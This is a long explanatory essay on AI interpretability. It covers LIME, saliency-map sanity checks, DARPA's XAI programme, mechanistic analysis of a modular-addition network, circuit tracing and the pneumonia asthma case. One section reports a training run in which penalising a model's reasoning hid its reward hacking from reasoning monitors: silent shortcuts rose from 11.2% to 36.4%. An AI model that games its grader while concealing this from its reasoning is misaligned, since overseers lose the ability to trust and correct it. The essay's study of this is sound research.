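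In 2016 people used the word "interpretability" for both properties and for several others. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) reviewed the literature and found that researchers wanted interpretable models for different reasons. These included trusting a model, discovering causes in the world, knowing whether a model would still work when conditions changed, giving a human decision-maker more information, and checking that decisions were fair. A method can serve one of these aims without serving another. For example, a diagnosis program that displays similar past cases gives a doctor useful information without showing how it reached its answer, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons specific enough to be proved wrong.

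Lipton also separated transparency from explanation after the fact. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each of its parts has a meaning, or because mathematicians understand the training procedure. The dispute over single neurons was about the second of these. An explanation after the fact is an account of a finished model in words, pictures or examples, and it may reveal nothing about how the model works. People offer only this kind of explanation for their own decisions, and Lipton remarks that they may decide by one process and explain by another.

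One of Lipton's examples was a game-playing system by Samantha Krening and colleagues, in which one model chose the moves and a second learned to explain the strategy by imitating what human players had said. Nothing in this arrangement ensured that the explanations matched the first model's actual reasons. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations until people like them might end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this to college admissions, where officials have cited virtues such as "leadership" to disguise discrimination.

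### Explaining any classifier with a simpler one

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They wrote that it could explain the predictions of any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". They recognised that an explanation can't be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model, so they aimed for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches how the model behaves on inputs close to the one in question.

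LIME treats the model as a sealed box. To explain why a program classified a message as atheist, it makes many copies of the message with some of the words deleted and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first word is still in the copy and 0 if it is not, and so on for the other words. LIME chooses the weights to make the following sum as small as possible, while limiting how many words may have a weight other than zero:

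Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The model's own score for a copy is f(z), and π(z) is larger for copies more like the original, so those copies count more. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. For pictures, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Two made-up models show when this works. Each one scores a message that contains the words "posting" and "faith".

| Words left in | First model's score | Second model's score |
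|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Posting" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Faith" only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The formula fits the first model exactly, with a constant of 0.3, a weight of 0.6 for "posting" and a weight of zero for "faith", so the explanation is short and faithful. The second model gives a high score when both words are present or both are absent. If the four copies count equally, the best formula for this model has a constant of 0.5 and a weight of zero for both words. This formula implies that neither word matters, although deleting either one from the full message cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.1.

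Ribeiro and colleagues knew about this weakness, and wrote that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, as the second model is. The formula's errors reveal the problem, since it misses every score in the second column by 0.4, and they suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. They also pointed out that the pieces might be the wrong ones for explaining a model's answer. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels every sepia photograph as retro.

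LIME's best result exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before, but LIME's explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The classifier relied on a quirk of the collection that would be useless anywhere else. In further experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers.

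These are good reasons to use the method, but they don't show that its explanations are reliable in general. LIME picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that LIME and similar tools blur the difference between correlation and causation. This matters most to people with the second of Lipton's aims. A word can change a model's score without causing anything in the world, so an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead a reader who takes it for an account of the disease or the market.

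### Heat maps of scrambled networks

For images, the usual explanation was a heat map, also known as a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S is the network's score for "bird", pixel number i gets the value

∂S/∂xᵢ

This is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Lipton had already warned that such a map holds only for the exact picture, and that changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Gradient maps also tend to look messy, so researchers developed variants. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Another, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network. The inventors of these variants were often guided by how good the maps looked.

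In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the maps at each stage. By the end, the network retained nothing from training, so a map that explained what it had learned should have changed completely. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from a late layer of the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from its combination with GradCAM stayed the same however many layers they randomized.

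With other methods, the map still looked similar to the original even when its values no longer correlated with it. When the map multiplied each pixel's gradient by its brightness, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. Suppose three pixels have brightnesses 1, 0 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2, the map's values are 0.5, 0 and −0.2. If the scrambled network's gradients are −0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the values are −0.3, 0 and 0.9. Both maps leave the dark pixel blank and colour the bright ones, so both trace the object. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", have reversed. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed values lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

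In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Several methods still produced maps that highlighted the strokes of a handwritten 0. The paper draws a comparison with medicine. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it can't have explained the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

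They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training, and its output looked very similar to some of the maps. People expect a good explanation of "bird" to pick out the bird, so almost any method that traces outlines will satisfy them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, notes that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Even passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way but may still be wrong about what the network used.

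### DARPA's programme

David Gunning presented DARPA's plans for explainable AI to possible bidders in August 2016. According to his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), existing systems left users with questions such as "Why did you do that?", but users should in future be able to say "I understand why", "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred". Gunning expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one more team to study the psychology of explanation. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software tools.

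*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the program's goal as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" matters because a convincing false explanation also increases trust. The program's teams could train deep networks to use features that people understand, choose models with a readable structure from the start, or infer a simple model from the behaviour of a complicated one, as LIME does. All three approaches were supposed to keep accuracy high.

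Gunning's measures of success all concerned the user. Evaluators would ask whether people found an explanation clear and useful, could predict what the system would do, made better decisions, and relied on the system when they should. Nobody had to check an explanation against the model's internal workings. The prediction test comes closest to such a check, because someone with a false idea of a system will eventually predict its behaviour wrongly, whereas an explanation only has to be plausible for users to rate it clear.

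By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies, most of them unsupervised. Matt Turek, who then managed the programme, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In a study of collapsed lungs, a system explained its diagnoses by showing radiologists examples of what it had learned. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is decent evidence that they understood the system, but it also shows that people can understand a model's answer without knowing whether it is right.

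Druce and colleagues, whose Amidar player had defeated them, were one of DARPA's teams. For their final study they used a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The human player commanded two groups of five marines against attackers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The team had planted hidden faults in the helper. One rule made it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew the true reason for each failure and could tell whether an explanation was faithful.

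After seeing explanations, the participants understood the helper better and scored higher. The study found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep fighting. This is the strongest result for explanation among the programme's published studies discussed here, because players acted on the explanations and their actions worked. However, the game was small and its planted faults were simple. An earlier, more complicated version had limited success, partly because the AI had too many behaviours to cover in the hour or so each participant had.

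Other participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it, saying that it "made no sense" because no human would fail in that way. They preferred explanations such as the helper being scared of big enemies. One participant described a helper that went for the biggest enemy and had to be rescued, when it was simply attacking the nearest one. In these cases, asking people which explanation they found convincing would have favoured the wrong one.

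### A forecast about explaining moves

The only numerical forecast about explanation comes from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, labels the item "Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game". The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2026. When the organisers repeated the survey in summer 2022, the median answer was 2031. Alexander lists the milestone as achieved in 2022, although he calls such grading "hard and subjective".

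ChatGPT apparently achieved this. It came out three months after the second survey closed, and the judges credited it with five milestones that respondents had just predicted were four to ten years away. One of those predicted waits was nine years, which matches the item on game moves. On this grading, the 2016 forecast came true four years before its median date of 2026. The early result doesn't make the forecast wrong, since a median puts half the probability on earlier years. It also isn't strong evidence of skill, because a forecast of even odds earns the same score whatever happens.

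Whether the grading is right depends on whether an explanation only has to satisfy a listener or also has to describe how the answer was produced. ChatGPT can discuss a chess move fluently, which may well satisfy a listener. But if another program chose the move, ChatGPT has no access to that program's calculations and can only say why a good player might make such a move. Lipton saw this weakness in Krening's system, where the words came from human players but the moves did not. If ChatGPT chose the move itself, it might still have made up the explanation afterwards.

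A faithful explanation would have to pass the kind of test that the Amidar player failed. If the program supposedly moved its knight to protect the queen, a tester could put the queen out of danger and see whether the program still moved the knight. Alexander doesn't describe any such check. The StarCraft study ran a similar one in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but only for one small game and an explanation system designed for that purpose. So the 2022 date holds if a plausible explanation is enough. If the explanation must be faithful, the StarCraft study achieved that earlier in a narrow setting, and the evidence from ChatGPT doesn't show that it has been achieved more generally.

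### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like a better source of explanations than Krening's arrangement, because the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but it may omit other influences on the answer.

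A tester can check this by changing the input, as with Amidar. Suppose a tester adds a note to a question saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the note is added, but its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. The omission is hard to notice without running the question both with and without the note, because the reasoning may still be a good argument for B.

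Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the automatic grader without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

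During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise applies to their number, which is only an approximation. The total would then have risen to 1,260. The number mentioned in the model's output would have fallen by about a tenth, from 888 to about 801, while the number not mentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

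In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Still, it demonstrates Lipton's 2016 warning almost exactly. A developer who rewards a model for acceptable explanations may get more of them while the behaviour behind them gets worse. The 11.2% at the start also shows that the model was taking silent shortcuts before the penalty had much effect.

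Some models may also be able to adjust their written reasoning when doing so serves a goal. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning. This doesn't show that the model uses that control to hide anything, but greater control makes the text alone weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

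### Which expectations came true

Lipton's warning that after-the-fact explanations can mislead is *borne out*, both as worded and as readers would have understood it. It was a fairly safe prediction, because Lipton claimed only that this could happen. But it was more useful than most safe predictions, because it came two years before Adebayo and colleagues showed that some widely used heat maps did not depend on what the network had learned.

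The claim that LIME can faithfully explain any classifier *failed* as worded, and Ribeiro and colleagues described exceptions in the paper that made it. Lipton described LIME as an attempt to explain a model's behaviour near one input, and this more modest claim is *partly borne out*. LIME can expose a model that relies on message headers, but its simple formula can't represent every model, even near one input.

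DARPA's goals were targets rather than forecasts. By the programme's own measures they are *partly borne out*, because explanations helped people with hard tasks and with an AI's mistakes, though not everywhere. If "I understand why" means knowing the model's real reasons, the verdict is *undecided*, because the programme mostly measured users. Only one team's work allows a direct check, and that team failed with Amidar and succeeded with StarCraft.

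The survey forecast is *borne out* if the explanation of the moves only has to be plausible, and *undecided* if it must be faithful. With less than a month of 2026 left, any leading model can easily produce a fluent explanation. Google's training run is a good reason not to accept such an explanation as faithful until someone changes the position on the board and checks that the model's moves change as the explanation implies.

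## Can the whole computation be understood?

A person can have a true explanation of one answer and still know very little about the network that gave it. The StarCraft players who worked out why their AI helper stopped attacking had learned one of its rules, but not how the whole program worked. Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious attempt to work out a network's computation from its internal parts. People who understand a mechanism in this sense can predict what the network will do on new inputs, change its behaviour by altering the part they think is responsible, and rebuild the computation from their own description and get the same answers. In 2016 and 2017, several well-known researchers doubted that anyone could understand the networks of the day this way.

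### Why people expected to fail

Castelvecchi's article, as reprinted in Scientific American, contains some of the bleakest remarks. Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, said of neural networks that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, thought people were "definitely losing ground to these algorithms". He expected computers to have trouble explaining themselves to us, and thought that at some point it would be "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog".

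Six months later Knight gave his article the subtitle "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." One of his examples was Deep Patient, a program that a team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. Doctors find schizophrenia very hard to predict, but Deep Patient predicted it surprisingly well, and the team's leader, Joel Dudley, could not say how. Clune told Knight that people's explanations of their own actions are probably incomplete, and that the same could be true of AI. He said it might be in the nature of intelligence that "only part of it is exposed to rational explanation" and the rest is instinctual, subconscious or inscrutable.

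Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) reported that some people went further and insisted interpretation was impossible. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), the writer David Weinberger described machines that are sometimes more accurate than people because they "think" in ways that people can't follow. *Wired* ran the essay under a headline about knowledge "we'll never understand".

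None of them set out the argument in full, but their remarks suggest three premises:

- Networks are too big. Nautilus mentions the difficulty of understanding 60 million numbers. Lipson compared networks with Eureqa, a program he had helped to write, which rediscovered laws of motion by watching pendulums. Its formulas usually had about a dozen adjustable numbers.
- Nobody designed them. Knight describes an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that followed no instructions from a programmer and had learned by watching a person drive. There was no plan to consult when it did something odd.
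- They may use concepts that people lack. Lipson imagined meeting aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour. They would struggle to tell us what they see.

Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, gave a different reason for doubt, which has more to do with the subject being learned than with the network. "There are things we cannot verbalize," he told Castelvecchi, adding that it takes 20 years to make a good doctor because the information isn't in books. If a subject has no short description, a network that has mastered it won't have one either.

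### The optimists and their pictures

The best evidence on the other side came from Chris Olah and colleagues, whose article *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed what the units of an image network respond to. They used GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. Their method starts with an image of random noise. If a is the activation of the chosen unit, each pixel x changes by a small step in the direction that raises a:

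new x = x + step × ∂a/∂x

After many repetitions, the image strongly excites the unit. Without further constraints, it is mostly meaningless high-frequency noise, so researchers also require, for example, that it still excites the unit when shifted or rotated slightly.

An image generated for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images for the same unit and forced them to differ. Some had no eyes, so the researchers changed their guess to fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly supported the new guess. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which nobody would have predicted from the dog-head guess.

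Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article *Feature Visualization* said that its researchers could now visualize what every neuron in the network detects. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to textures, patterns and parts of objects. But knowing what each neuron detects does not explain how the network works. *Feature Visualization* itself admitted that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and pointed out that hundreds of directions interact. The optimists of 2017 had a research programme and some striking pictures, but they did not forecast that anyone would understand a whole network. The phrase "will be understood" summarizes what readers took from their work.

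In 2020 Olah and colleagues turned from the units to the connections between them. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) summarises their argument that studying neurons together with the weights that join them reveals meaningful algorithms, which they called circuits. Suppose that a car unit has large positive weights from a window unit in the upper part of a picture and from a wheel unit in the lower part. A person can read those weights as a rule that windows above wheels mean a car, and can test the rule by switching off the wheel unit. Such circuits explain parts of a network, and the researchers may have found the easy parts first.

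### A network that adds on a circle

A complete account needed a much smaller network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied one that does modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

The network was a transformer, the type used for language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. This meant the network had learned some general method of adding, which the researchers set out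 to identify.

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and because a full turn changes nothing, the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. The network never handles the angles themselves. It has learned a table that gives the sine and cosine for every number, and it combines the entries for a and b in its attention and neurons:

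cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine has its largest value, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the correct c scores 1 and every other candidate scores less.

A circle with seven numbers is easier to follow. On it, 5 + 4 is 9, which becomes 2 after subtracting 7. At frequency 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. These angles add up to 463 degrees, the same position as 103 degrees, where 2 is.

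| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the neighbouring answers come close. Adding a second frequency increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

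### Does the account pass the tests?

Nanda and colleagues ran tests that this explanation could have failed. Its appeal alone would be weak evidence, because heat maps of scrambled networks were appealing too.

For every pair of inputs, the network scores each of 113 candidate answers, about 1.4 million scores in all. The researchers approximated these scores with a sum of five cosines, fitting only the size of each cosine to the data. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell to about a fifth of its original value.

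They also changed the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. In the neurons, the five frequencies occupy ten directions, one for each sine and cosine. Removing those ten directions gave a loss of 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal odds.

Nanda and colleagues also used this account to explain how the network had trained. They measured how well it would perform using only the five frequencies, and found that the circle method was developing from about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Most of the jump came while the network was discarding what it had memorised. But they could not predict when a jump would occur.

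They say they "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, which is a slight overstatement. A formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but they left the other 79 unchanged. A replacement that outperforms the original is also not an exact copy, because it leaves out whatever made the original slightly worse. Even so, no account of an image network or a language model from the period is nearly as complete.

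### No designer, and unfamiliar concepts

Training produced the circle method without anyone writing it into the network, and people then read it from the weights. So the premise that nobody designed these systems is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. In an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also arise without anyone intending them. Biologists have explained many of those mechanisms. Clune's comparison with the brain also leaves out an advantage. AI researchers can record every activation in a network, delete any part and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a person.

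Small networks trained on modular multiplication are a good test of the premise about unfamiliar concepts. Researchers who looked for circles in these networks found every frequency in use at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had analyzed the networks in the wrong terms. In the right terms, these networks too use a few frequencies, because they turn multiplication into addition.

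The trick is a form of logarithm. With 7 as the modulus, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so each nonzero number has its own exponent. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their exponents. For 2 and 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ leaves the remainder 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. The exponents also wrap around, so the network can add them on a circle.

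So a network that had seemed alien was doing something mathematicians have understood for centuries. Arithmetic is a favourable case because people already have so many concepts for it. In Castelvecchi's article, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network that learns to predict breast cancer from mammograms using signs that no doctor knows about. A doctor could still learn those signs, though. People can't see a fourth primary colour, but they can build an instrument that measures it. The pessimists' conclusion requires concepts that people can't learn, not just unfamiliar ones, and nobody has yet produced an example.

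Another group found that small networks can learn a different method for the same additions, which it named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method described here. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a single model can run several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews more cases. Changing the training settings changed the circuits. Transformers used a handful of frequencies, while a simpler type of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. One group proposed a general method meant to cover both addition and the combining of permutations, but other researchers then trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. An explanation of one network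 may therefore not hold for another that does the same job, so researchers have to check it again for each network.

### Size, and what a description can leave out

The premise about size has held up best. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need almost two years to read 60 million. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The addition network has over 200,000 weights, yet its method can be described on a page because addition has a short description. Mallat's doubt therefore matters more than Lipson's. Nobody knows how long the shortest accurate description of everything a language model does would be, and it may be very long.

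Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to analyze one small network, and they thought researchers would have to automate the analysis before it could work on larger models.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, automates part of it for language models. In these models, attention moves information between words, and blocks of neurons process the information at each word. The method trains a substitute for those blocks, related to the sparse autoencoder, that approximates their outputs using features people can more easily label. To study one prompt, the method holds the model's attention pattern fixed. The features' effects on one another then add up. If a feature for capital cities has a strength of 2.0, for example, 1.4 of it might come from a feature for France, 0.9 from one for questions about cities and −0.3 from something else.

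An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. Researchers can test the graph by strengthening or weakening a feature in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

*Circuit Tracing* used the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model, and a companion paper used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits in Haiku. This would have been hard to discover by reading the model's answers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations have since worked together on replications and extensions, as Neuronpedia describes, so the finding doesn't rest on one company's word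 that the method works.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. Because the attention pattern is fixed, a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so a general claim about the model requires many graphs. The substitute is also a rough copy of the model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest version agreed with the original model about the most likely next token on 50% of prompts. On the other half, the substitute on its own would have written something else, so the features must be missing some of what the model does. Even when the two models agree on a token, that doesn't show they reached it in the same way. For the addition network, replacing the original with the description improved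 the answers. By the same test, the description of a language model is still far from complete.

### An argument that it can never be done

Most of the remarks from 2016 and 2017 were asides to journalists. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes a fuller case for impossibility. It was published too late to score here, but it shows what the pessimists would need to prove.

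Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, imagines a network that decides on a mortgage using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. Listing all hundred with their weights just copies the network, and nobody learns anything from it. He concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable.

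To make this rigorous, he compares explaining to compressing a file without losing any of it. There are 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. The argument is sound and can be strengthened, since fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But it is about strings in general, and training doesn't pick networks at random. The addition network's 1.4 million scores, for example, compressed extremely well.

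His definition is also strict, since it requires an explanation to be "100% accurate". Even the circle method fails by that standard, because it leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Explanations in physics and medicine would fail too. Someone could accept the proof and still think that people understand how the network adds.

Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. He maps an AI's decisions onto statements of arithmetic and their explanations onto proofs, but concedes that the mapping need not preserve what a decision is about. The argument does not seem to apply to a network's own answer, because the network produced it by a finite series of additions and multiplications. Writing them all out proves that the network gives that answer, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

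A more modest point about human limits survives. Yampolskiy notes that anyone could in principle turn a network into an enormous list of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. His main concern is superintelligence, and he accepts that simple systems in restricted settings can be explained. For the largest models, no proof on either side settles whether people can divide the work into pieces small enough to grasp and still trust the whole.

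### "Cannot" and "will", by size

Nobody attached a date to either claim, and both were about networks in general. They get different verdicts depending on the size of the network:

| What is to be understood | "Cannot be understood" | "Will be understood" |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks with simple tasks | Failed | Borne out |
| Parts of large networks | Failed | Partly borne out |
| Whole frontier models | Undecided | Undecided |

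For small networks, the addition case is enough to refute the general claim that the whole computation cannot be understood. The prediction that it will be understood has held up for simple arithmetic and little else.

In larger networks, people have understood particular mechanisms. Researchers worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, judges that one number is greater than another, and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used the task to check circuit tracing against a known answer. The verdict on "will" is only "partly borne out" because such successes are scattered and the descriptions are incomplete. Blind audits also provide evidence about parts of large models. Someone plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is look for it with or without access to the model's internals. If access helps, that is a good reason to examine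 a model's internals before release, but investigators can find a flaw without understanding the rest of the model.

Whole frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, are far from passing any of the tests that the addition network passed. So Knight's subtitle still accurately describes the most advanced systems nearly ten years later. But a decade without understanding them doesn't show that they can't be understood, particularly when the methods have improved so much and the early 2026 work on neurons is so recent.

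Lipson's "losing ground" is *borne out* for the leading models, which have grown far faster than the networks that anyone can explain completely. Clune's suggestion to Knight is *too vague to score* as worded, because he said only that it "might" be so and didn't say how large the inexplicable part would be. Many readers would have taken him to mean that some of what these systems do can never be explained. That claim is *undecided* and will be difficult to refute, since a critic can always point to whatever nobody has explained yet.

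## Must a model be understood before it is used?

Hospitals, banks and carmakers can use a neural network long before anyone can explain it. Between 2015 and 2018 researchers argued about whether they should, and often treated three separate claims as one: a technical claim that the most accurate models are the hardest to interpret, a judgement that nobody should leave important decisions to an opaque model, and a forecast that people would refuse to use such models or governments would forbid them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, even if interpretable models were just as accurate, companies might still choose opaque ones because they take less work to build.

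### The asthma rule

The best-known case against opaque models comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, the network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about each patient, had 0.77. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

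Another program in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. In the 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that when he asked the project's doctors about this rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

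Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and that 20% would die if doctors sent them home. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, so it will pass a test on further records from the same hospitals. But a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home would quadruple the asthmatics' death rate.

The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues reasonably assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They could have checked by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in some records and comparing the predicted risks. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they rejected it because it might contain other faults that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women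 might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case the network would recommend sending them home. A readable model can reveal such a fault even if nobody suspected it and thought to test for it by changing the inputs.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a more flexible kind of readable model:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, cancer) + …

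Each f for a single fact is a curve that a doctor can view on a graph. The curve for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 at 85. A few terms cover pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each of those as a coloured grid. The model has 56 terms in all. Asthma again lowers the predicted risk, and so do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A doctor can delete a misleading term or redraw its curve.

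The model was also accurate. The table compares its AUC with those of random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that each combine many small models. It covers pneumonia deaths and a larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
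| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
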